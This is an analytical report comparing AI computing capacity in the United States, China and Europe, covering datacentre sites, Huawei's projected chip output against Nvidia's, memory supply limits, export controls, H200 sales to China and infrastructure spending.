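Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger campus than Horinger, elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts in October 2026, or 11% of Colossus 2's compute in early November. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips. They are Ascend 910Cs, like most of those at Horinger, but the estimate works out to about 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 480 at Horinger. Horinger's few thousand older chips can't explain the whole difference, so some of it is probably estimation error. The American advantage per megawatt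 is 2.1 times using the Ulanqab figures, compared with 2.5 times using Horinger's.

Some American datacentres, like Chinese ones, have low compute per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had more power than Colossus 2 in early November but about a quarter less compute. Amazon equips its sites with its own Trainium chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest.

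In Europe, Epoch AI has applied the same methods to a campus at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, though it may not be Europe's largest operating AI site. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* put it at 32,000 H100-equivalents on 33 megawatts in July 2026, about 3% of Colossus 2. Sines had a fifth of Horinger's power but two fifths of its compute, because European buyers can get current Nvidia chips.

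| Site | Date (2026) | Main chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, US | Early November | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, US | November | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, China | October | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 |
| Horinger, China | Early November | Huawei Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
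| Sines, Portugal | July | Nvidia B300 | 32,000 | 33 MW | 970 |

Companies have announced much more capacity than they have running. Start Campus, the developer at Sines, plans 1.2 gigawatts by 2030, about 36 times what was operating there in July. The Chinese datacentre company VNET plans a 10-gigawatt project that includes the Ulanqab campus, where working capacity is about 2% of that total.

### The cluster survey of 2025

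Before the site directory existed, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and co-authors, was the main public evidence on where AI clusters were located. It compiled reports on individual GPU clusters into an Epoch AI database. In that database, as of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom, which had long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

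The survey's coverage of China was incomplete, which by itself would make its 15% estimate of China's share too low. But chip records indicate a share of about 10% or less. The most likely explanation is that the survey also missed a great deal of American capacity, which would inflate China's share, since companies such as Google and Amazon don't publish lists of their clusters. The United States has also added most of the world's new compute since the survey, so the 15% figure is out of date.

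For clusters still under construction, the database's entries had to be based on company promises. Its forecast of 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 by early or mid-2026 followed a statement by Elon Musk. The site had roughly 440,000 in mid-June. That was reasonably close for a site under construction, but the database also lists rumoured projects, and its entries for planned clusters are much weaker evidence than images of working cooling towers.

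### Why general datacentre statistics flatter Europe

Europe looks much stronger in statistics that cover every kind of datacentre. The European Data Centre Association, the industry's trade body, counts 14,784 megawatts of IT capacity in Europe in 2025, up 40% from 10,539 in 2023, according to Data Centre Solutions' *The evolution of Europe's data centre landscape*.

*Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, gives SemiAnalysis's figures of 56 gigawatts operating in the United States and 24 in China. SemiAnalysis sells its datacentre model and doesn't publish it, so outsiders can't easily check these figures. They are also a year newer than the European ones.

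Europe accounts for about 16% of the total of the three figures. China reportedly has more capacity than the rest of Asia combined, so including the rest of Asia would lower Europe's share to between 12% and 16%. The consulting firm Roland Berger expects Europe's share of world datacentre capacity to decline. Its *AI infrastructure* (2026) names grid access, energy costs, regulation and a shortage of sites as the main barriers.

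Most of the European capacity runs ordinary cloud services, storage and business software rather than AI. Europe 2031 includes a register of AI datacentres of at least 10 megawatts and projects that their combined capacity will reach only about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That would be less than a seventh of the capacity the trade body counted for all datacentres a year earlier.

AI takes up a far larger share of datacentre capacity in the United States than in Europe. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI datacentres at the start of 2026. If 72% of that was American, as the customs figures suggest, the United States had more than 21 gigawatts, or well over a third of its 56-gigawatt datacentre total. This estimate is rough, partly because the 72% is a share of computing power rather than of gigawatts. The European AI figure is from a later date than the American one, so the comparison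 understates the gap.

Europe has about a quarter of America's total datacentre capacity but less than a tenth of its AI datacentre capacity. Growth figures for all datacentres can therefore mislead about AI. European datacentre capacity grew by about 18% a year between 2023 and 2025, which is healthy for cloud computing, but world AI capacity has been more than doubling each year.

Europe 2031's figures may slightly overstate Europe's share of world AI compute. The paper puts that share at roughly 5%, which would have been 1.5 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and estimates that world compute grows about 2.2 times a year. At that rate the world would have some 66 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Europe's 2 gigawatts would be only 3% of the total.

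The register could overstate capacity, because some announced sites may open late or never, or understate it, because others may not be public yet. It also leaves out general cloud datacentres that contain some AI chips. Europe 2031 expects their AI capacity to be small, but the large American cloud companies run many such datacentres in Europe and could add AI chips to them without announcing an AI project. The customs figures, with their ceiling of about 18%, don't rule out a higher European total.

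### Where Europe's AI capacity is and who owns it

Most of Europe's AI capacity is now in the Nordic countries. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026), which draws on the same register, lists 101 publicly known projects and puts the Nordic countries in the lead. Cheap electricity is one reason. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* reports that a site near Narvik will pay 4 to 5 cents per unit for local hydropower, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe.

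The Narvik site in Norway was still under construction in August 2026. Epoch AI expected it to have 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 megawatts by the end of the year, or about 2,900 per megawatt. That is more than twice the density of Colossus 2 and implies a newer generation of chips. If Narvik opens as projected, it will have over three times the compute that Horinger had in November, with about half the power.

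France has the largest plans but is not yet ahead of the Nordic countries. A few big projects, including a SoftBank datacentre and a campus for the French AI developer Mistral, account for much of its expected capacity. Euronews (2026) mentions a 240-megawatt project near Lille that was not yet operating in March. It also mentions a site at Lappeenranta in Finland, due to open in 2027, and one at Strängnäs in Sweden that could reach 350 to 750 megawatts.

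Sines is the clearest example of an AI datacentre site already operating on the Iberian peninsula. The next building there will have 200 megawatts of capacity, and The Next Web reports that Nscale, a British cloud company, is to supply 66,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

London is one of Europe's five traditional datacentre hubs, along with Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. But the United Kingdom had only a marginal role in AI in the cluster survey, and the large British site in the register is a project that runs to 2031. The old hubs grew around cloud customers and network connections, whereas the newest AI sites tend to be where land and power are available.

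Companies from other countries can own and use the chips in a European datacentre. At Sines in Portugal, Start Campus develops the site, the British company Nscale owns the chips, and the American company Microsoft uses them to serve its cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks Nscale and Microsoft probably have the same arrangement at Narvik. Both sites add to Europe's total in the register, and both would count as European-owned if "Europe" includes the United Kingdom. European AI developers can use the chips at either site only by renting them, most likely from Microsoft.

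Two sites are too few to show how common this is. Europe 2031 breaks down regional and national shares by location, so they don't show how much of the 2 gigawatts belongs to European companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of the region's cloud market, so American companies probably own or use a large part of that capacity.

### Counting buildings

Datacentre counts are the least useful of the common measures. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* reports, citing CNN, that Stanford research found about ten times as many AI datacentres in the United States as in China. The figure probably comes from Stanford HAI's count of 5,427 American and 449 Chinese datacentres, which includes general datacentres as well as AI ones. Epoch AI's 99 sites hold perhaps half of the world's AI compute, so the great majority of the 5,427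 must have little to do with large-scale AI.

Counting datacentres also treats Colossus 2 the same as a small building full of office servers. Dividing SemiAnalysis's 56 gigawatts by Stanford's count gives an average of about 10 megawatts per American datacentre, roughly a hundredth of Colossus 2. The same division for China gives 53 megawatts. Chinese datacentres are unlikely to be five times as large on average, so the Chinese count probably misses many buildings or counts whole campuses as single datacentres. According to Világgazdaság, the city of Ulanqab alone has 89 datacentres operating or planned, equal to a fifth of Stanford's total for China.

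## What production models show about China's chip supply to 2030

Huawei designed the chips at Horinger and produces more AI compute than any other Chinese company, so its output largely determines how fast China can add computing power without imports. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, last updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind through 2030, at first because of a memory shortage and later because its chips are too slow.

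### From memory to compute in 2026

Epoch AI's model starts with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because Huawei has more trouble getting it than any other input. The model estimates how much HBM Huawei can obtain from each source and how many chips that memory can equip, then converts the chips into H100-equivalents.

One source is a stockpile of about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, which Chinese firms bought before American controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Its other assumptions imply that Huawei had used about 7.6 million of them by the end of 2025, including those lost when a fifth of chips failed in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would equip about 280,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei also put smuggled HBM into some of its 2025 chips, which left enough of the stockpile for another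 150,000 chips.

Chinese-made HBM comes from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC. Together they can supply enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips. Newly smuggled HBM might be enough for 80,000 more, but Epoch AI infers this from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips and calls it highly speculative.

Half of Huawei's output uses no HBM. The Ascend 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but probably uses a slower, cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR suits the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt, which needs less memory traffic than generating the answer.

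| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

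(Epoch AI's total implies the 0.8 for the 910C.) Foreign memory accounts for more than 40% of the compute in the table, and Chinese HBM for only 14%.

The new chips do less arithmetic than the 910C because Huawei made the processor smaller. The 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each, and Huawei expects to depend much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, so SMIC can get more working chips from a wafer.

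Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per chip. The gap between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

Number of chips: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million = 3.9

Performance per chip: 3.9 ÷ 0.59 = 6.6

Total compute: 3.9 × 6.6 = about 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. Huawei would produce about 15% as much compute as Nvidia if it made as many chips without improving them, and about 25% if it matched Nvidia's chip quality without making more chips.

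The chip count matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but is harder to reconcile with Huawei's revenue forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, says the company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That is $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. Huawei may keep many chips for its own datacentres, sell the 950PR cheaply, or make fewer chips than the model's estimate. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

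*China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, starts from published estimates of Huawei's chip production instead of from the supply of memory chips. In its middle case, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027. Their combined computing power would be under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Doubling the number of chips would raise those figures to about 4% and 2%.

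McGuire's middle case, which put Huawei's 2025 output at 400,000 chips, was probably too low. Epoch AI has since estimated 800,000, the same as his high case. This hardly affects his conclusion, because Huawei is far behind even in the high case. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both use the companies' published plans and figures from SemiAnalysis.

### Why memory is the limit now and chip performance later

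The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026. To see what China could sustain without it, Epoch AI also modelled a case in which Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

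In this case, Huawei produces about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output rises to nearly 100 million in 2028, so Huawei's share is still about 1%. The gap comes from how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
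| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

Memory explains most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 chip performance matters almost as much. CXMT will be making far more HBM by then, while Nvidia will have moved to chips that do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Huawei could put less memory next to each processor, but it would then need more processors, and SMIC might not be able to make enough.

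The 1% figure leaves out the 950PR and any other chip without HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 950PRs a year, it would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents and raise its 2028 share to around 1.4%. Huawei's plans through 2029 don't include more chips of this kind, though a memory shortage could change them. Huawei's share is also higher when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, rising from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is the more relevant measure for the part of inference in which a model writes its answer.

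Chip performance depends partly on how many transistors fit on a piece of silicon. The densest chips must be printed with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China can't buy these machines, so SMIC uses an older method and exposes the same wafer several times. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

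Huawei nevertheless plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so most of the improvement will have to come from larger pieces of silicon, or more of them in each chip. Larger pieces are much more likely to be defective. Suppose 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. With defects equally common, the share of working processors at 800 square millimetres would be:

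0.70^(800 ÷ 137) = about 12%

Even if Huawei keeps to its plan, the 970 will only roughly match the B200, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is much rougher. Analysts' forecasts imply that CXMT could devote about ten times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes an 18-fold increase for China as a whole and another doubling of chip performance. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. Compared with Nvidia's output in 2030, the percentage would be lower, for example 6% to 9% if Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030.

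Smuggled memory would raise Huawei's output but leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as China's own industry could supply to it in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. The memory alone would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### What American export controls cover

The October 2022 controls cover AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. McGuire says the limits apply to both processing power and memory bandwidth. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies based in China, wherever the chips were going, and to any buyer in about 40 countries.

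Chinese designers also can't legally have advanced AI chips made at TSMC or other foreign foundries. Huawei got around this in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through an intermediary. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Because TSMC made so many, it is unclear how many SMIC can make. If SMIC's capacity limits production more than memory supply does, Epoch AI's figures for Chinese production are too high.

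The American controls on memory cover HBM that a company exports separately. The H200 contains a type of HBM that these controls would stop Nvidia from selling to China as a separate product.

Controls on chipmaking tools cover advanced lithography machines and some of the equipment for stacking chips, such as tools that fill vertical connections with copper. They leave out many machines that bond one layer of silicon to another.

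The rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026, also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). American officials see a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to China. Chips already on their way under firm orders can arrive under the old rules until December 21.

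The rule also makes it harder for foundries to accept orders from designers they know little about. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries must presume an advanced chip is controlled unless its designer is approved or authorised, or they can show otherwise, which they now have fewer ways to do. This could prevent another purchase like Huawei's from TSMC, but it also affects allies. Designers based in Israel, for instance, can't qualify as "authorised", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule may still change, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department is accepting comments until January 18, 2027.

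### H200 sales from December 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January, a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff when they entered the country for testing.

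The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster.

By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones. It allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200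 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

On November 17, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter to October 25, but had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the announcement came days after Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of these sales, left as chief executive.

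The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the number of chips in Hong Kong. At the price of an H100, 600,000 chips would cost at least $15 billion. Either Nvidia sold most of them in earlier quarters, or it had not yet counted them as sales, or the reported number of chips is too high.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that week but announced no settlement on chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new American controls among the main threats to better relations. At the start of December, American policy still allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in principle, but Nvidia was not selling them and Beijing was not admitting them in large numbers.

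### What large H200 exports would do

McGuire wrote his article to argue against the H200 decision. He calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than it could produce domestically in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. He argued that Chinese developers could then close much of the gap with American models, and that Chinese cloud companies would have enough chips to build datacentres abroad and compete with American cloud companies.

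Epoch AI's model supports the calculation. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. They would also more than double the compute that China had at the end of 2025. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would still make only 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so McGuire's date may be too early.

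His claim about the size of Chinese datacentres holds up less well now. If four companies had shared the chips equally and each had put its 750,000 in one place, each site would have been almost three times the size of the largest datacentre of late 2025. But by November 2026, Colossus 2 had about twice the compute of one such site.

Exports on this scale didn't happen, largely because of China. Beijing refused the H20, and when the United States offered a better chip, Beijing restricted that too. McGuire had thought the first refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump never agreed to sell, but its actions also fit a policy of protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would add about two thirds as much compute as Huawei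 makes in a year.

Supporters of exports, including Huang, argue that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. The model gives this argument little support in the short run. Memory supply limits Huawei's output, so more customers wouldn't let it make many more chips in 2026 or 2027. In the longer run, though, extra revenue could pay for research, and more customers could help Huawei improve its software.

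### How Huawei could do better than the model

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will connect 8,192. If each chip is equivalent to half an H100, one SuperPoD will have the computing power of about 4,100 H100s, or 23 of Nvidia's current 72-chip systems.

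In Nvidia's system, however, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. A SuperPoD arranges its chips in racks of 64, joins 16 racks into a group and then joins eight groups, so data that has to travel far may be slowed by congestion. The SuperPoD should work best with models made up of many specialised parts, or "experts", only a few of which handle each piece of text. Spreading the experts over many chips means that each chip has less to store, and the messages between chips are mostly tiny. Huawei hasn't published the figures that outsiders would need to judge how well the whole system performs.

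Linking chips can help Huawei get more work out of each one, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. If Nvidia's chips averaged 40% of their rated speed and Huawei's averaged 80%, the gap in 2026 would fall from 26 times to 13. But the evidence so far suggests that Huawei's chips fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, found that a 910C did only 60% of the work of an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of an H100's. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, the gap would be about 35 times.

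Huawei's software is one reason for the shortfall, and it could improve with use. Nvidia's programming tools became good partly because leading AI developers kept finding problems for Nvidia to fix. Export controls now push Chinese developers towards Huawei, which could learn quickly from them because many publish their models and share technical details. Better software could bring large gains. In a test cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia system produced almost five times as much text with one inference program as with another. But many such improvements would also help Nvidia's customers.

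DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still did most of its inference on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but says they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

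Huawei's estimated 2026 output would fill eight clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so Chinese firms' claims to have trained models entirely on domestic chips are compatible with the production estimates. A successful training run would show that the chips and software work, but not that China has enough chips to also run many experiments and serve large numbers of users.

Other Chinese chipmakers add little to Huawei's output. McGuire estimated that if Cambricon sold the 300,000 chips it hoped to, their compute would equal about 12% of Huawei's in his high case for 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic production, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is less than 5% of Nvidia's output, and many of the other Chinese companies need the same memory as Huawei. Counting every company would widen the gap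 between the two countries, because Google's TPUs add far more to the American total than the other Chinese chipmakers add to China's.

Huawei's main long-term plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area without EUV machines, and China can still import many of the tools it requires. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and it reports that its 2026 folded phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both layers have to work and the heat is difficult to remove. Huawei doesn't plan a folded version of its Ascend AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

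The Next Web's *Huawei scientist says Nvidia will soon hit the same chip wall* reports Huawei's argument that physical limits will soon slow Nvidia too. If so, the gap in chip performance could stop growing sooner than assumed in the model, but Huawei would still be several years behind.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them until after 2030. Even if early success let SMIC match TSMC's transistor density in 2028, and nothing else changed, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using Chinese HBM would only fall from about 100 times to about 50.

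*Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, is more optimistic about China. It predicts that China's industry will stop depending on foreign suppliers for ordinary memory by 2027, for HBM4-class memory by 2028, and for AI processors in 2027 or 2028. But Futurum accepts that SMIC can't move far beyond its present processes without EUV. It forecasts independence rather than equal output, and a self-sufficient Chinese industry could still produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's compute.

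### Exposure to supply shocks

The production models assume that trade with Taiwan and South Korea continues normally. In an October 2026 report, Daniel Carey of Epoch AI examined what happens if it doesn't, modelling both a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of the American and Chinese economies. He estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

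The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a car factory buys $10 of chips and $50 of electronic parts for every $1,000 of cars, and chips make up a fifth of the value of the parts. The cars then depend on $20 of chips, half of which don't appear in the factory's own chip purchases. If A is the table of direct purchases per dollar of output, the total that each industry needs from every other is:

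A + A² + A³ + …

Each term adds one more layer of suppliers. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses the same kind of data to trace countries' dependence on chips. It relies on new tables that separate semiconductors from the wider computer and electronics industry.

China's higher exposure is plausible because it assembles so many of the world's electronic goods. An earlier study, produced in 2022 for the American semiconductor industry, found a smaller difference. It estimated that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, a ratio of about 1.5, according to Finviz, citing the New York Times. The two ratios measure different things, but both suggest that China has more to lose. Still, the United States might not cope well. In an exercise with American officials and companies, described in *Supply Chain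 Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, RAND found generally no good short-term responses to the disruption that would follow a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan.

For AI chips alone, the United States may be more exposed than China to a disruption in Taiwan. Nvidia relies on TSMC, while SMIC can make Huawei's newest processors in China. The economics consultancy Chmura says 94% of American GPU imports came from Taiwan as of January 2026, though most GPUs probably enter the country inside other equipment. If production in Taiwan stopped, Nvidia could lose most of its annual output of 23 million H100-equivalents, while Huawei might continue at close to its usual rate. American companies would keep their existing chips, and so their lead in total compute, but would have trouble adding more.

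The United States also depends on China for older chips and raw materials. *Chained to China* (2025), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that Chinese overproduction of older chips could drive other makers out of business. These chips go into most electronic devices, including military ones. China can also restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing had suspended a ban on selling them to the United States until late November 2026.

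A full break in the chip trade between the United States and China would be expensive for American companies even without a crisis over Taiwan. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that they would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and those in the EU $15 billion. Long argues for minimal export controls because lower sales leave American chipmakers with less to spend on research. But the estimate covers the whole semiconductor industry, and controls on AI chips affect only part of it.

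## What spending and electricity data show about the pace of building

To add compute, a region needs money for chips and buildings, and electricity to run them. American companies are spending at least five times as much as Chinese ones on AI infrastructure in 2026. Europe is far behind both, and most of the large European figures are plans or forecasts.

### What American companies have spent

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report their capital spending every quarter, so the American figures are the most reliable. After their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026. Amazon and Google have each raised their plans by about $20 billion since January. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined plans at $720 billion to $740 billion as of late October, of which they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September.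 Five large technology companies spent just over $400 billion in all of 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites slightly lower figures from the Financial Times, of $207 billion for the third quarter and $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's third-quarter total is higher, at $210 billion, apparently because he includes Amazon's finance leases.

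These totals only approximate American AI spending, because they cover the companies' investment worldwide, including in Europe, and some of it is unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested in the third quarter. The totals also leave out other large American spenders, such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88 billion in 2026.

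Money is getting tighter even for these companies. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45 billion short a year later. They are borrowing more, and investors have begun to object. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Still, Amazon and Google expect to spend more in 2027. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering datacentre capacity.

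### Chinese spending and what it buys

Company accounts give the best comparison with China. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about 253 billion yuan, or $38 billion, between April and September 2026. The four American companies spent about ten times as much in the same six months. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025.

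Estimates of industry-wide spending in China depend on which companies they include. According to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), the Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about twice their 2025 total, and Rhodium puts China's build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level. SemiAnalysis expects about $100 billion from four companies: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

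ByteDance's spending is the hardest to estimate because the company is not listed and doesn't publish full accounts. It is considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026). If it spends that much, SemiAnalysis's total is probably too low, since Alibaba and Tencent spent $38 billion in six months. If the 13 listed companies Rhodium counts don't include ByteDance, Rhodium's total for China is also too low.

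A dollar also buys less compute in China. Goldman Sachs, cited in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), estimates that Chinese chips require two to four times as much capital spending per unit of compute as imported ones. Rhodium's $139 billion is about 19% of what the four American companies plan to spend. If all of it were spent on Chinese chips, it would buy about 5% to 10% as much compute as the American companies' spending. That fits the ownership records, in which Chinese companies hold about 7% as much compute as the five American hyperscalers.

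State funding does not close the gap. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of datacentres. Trivium China (2026) points out that officials had already announced this sum in January 2025, as a projection of total investment. The sum comes to about $60 billion a year and probably overlaps with what companies are spending anyway. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion over a decade, but in many strategic industries besides AI.

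Alibaba appears to be keeping its 2025 promise to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, with total capital spending of about 244 billion yuan from April 2025 to September 2026. Its longer-term plans are less certain. In September 2026, it announced a much larger goal of over 20 gigawatts of datacentre capacity by 2032. Two months later, after the new American rule on remote access to chips, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that Alibaba might reduce its long-term computing targets, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

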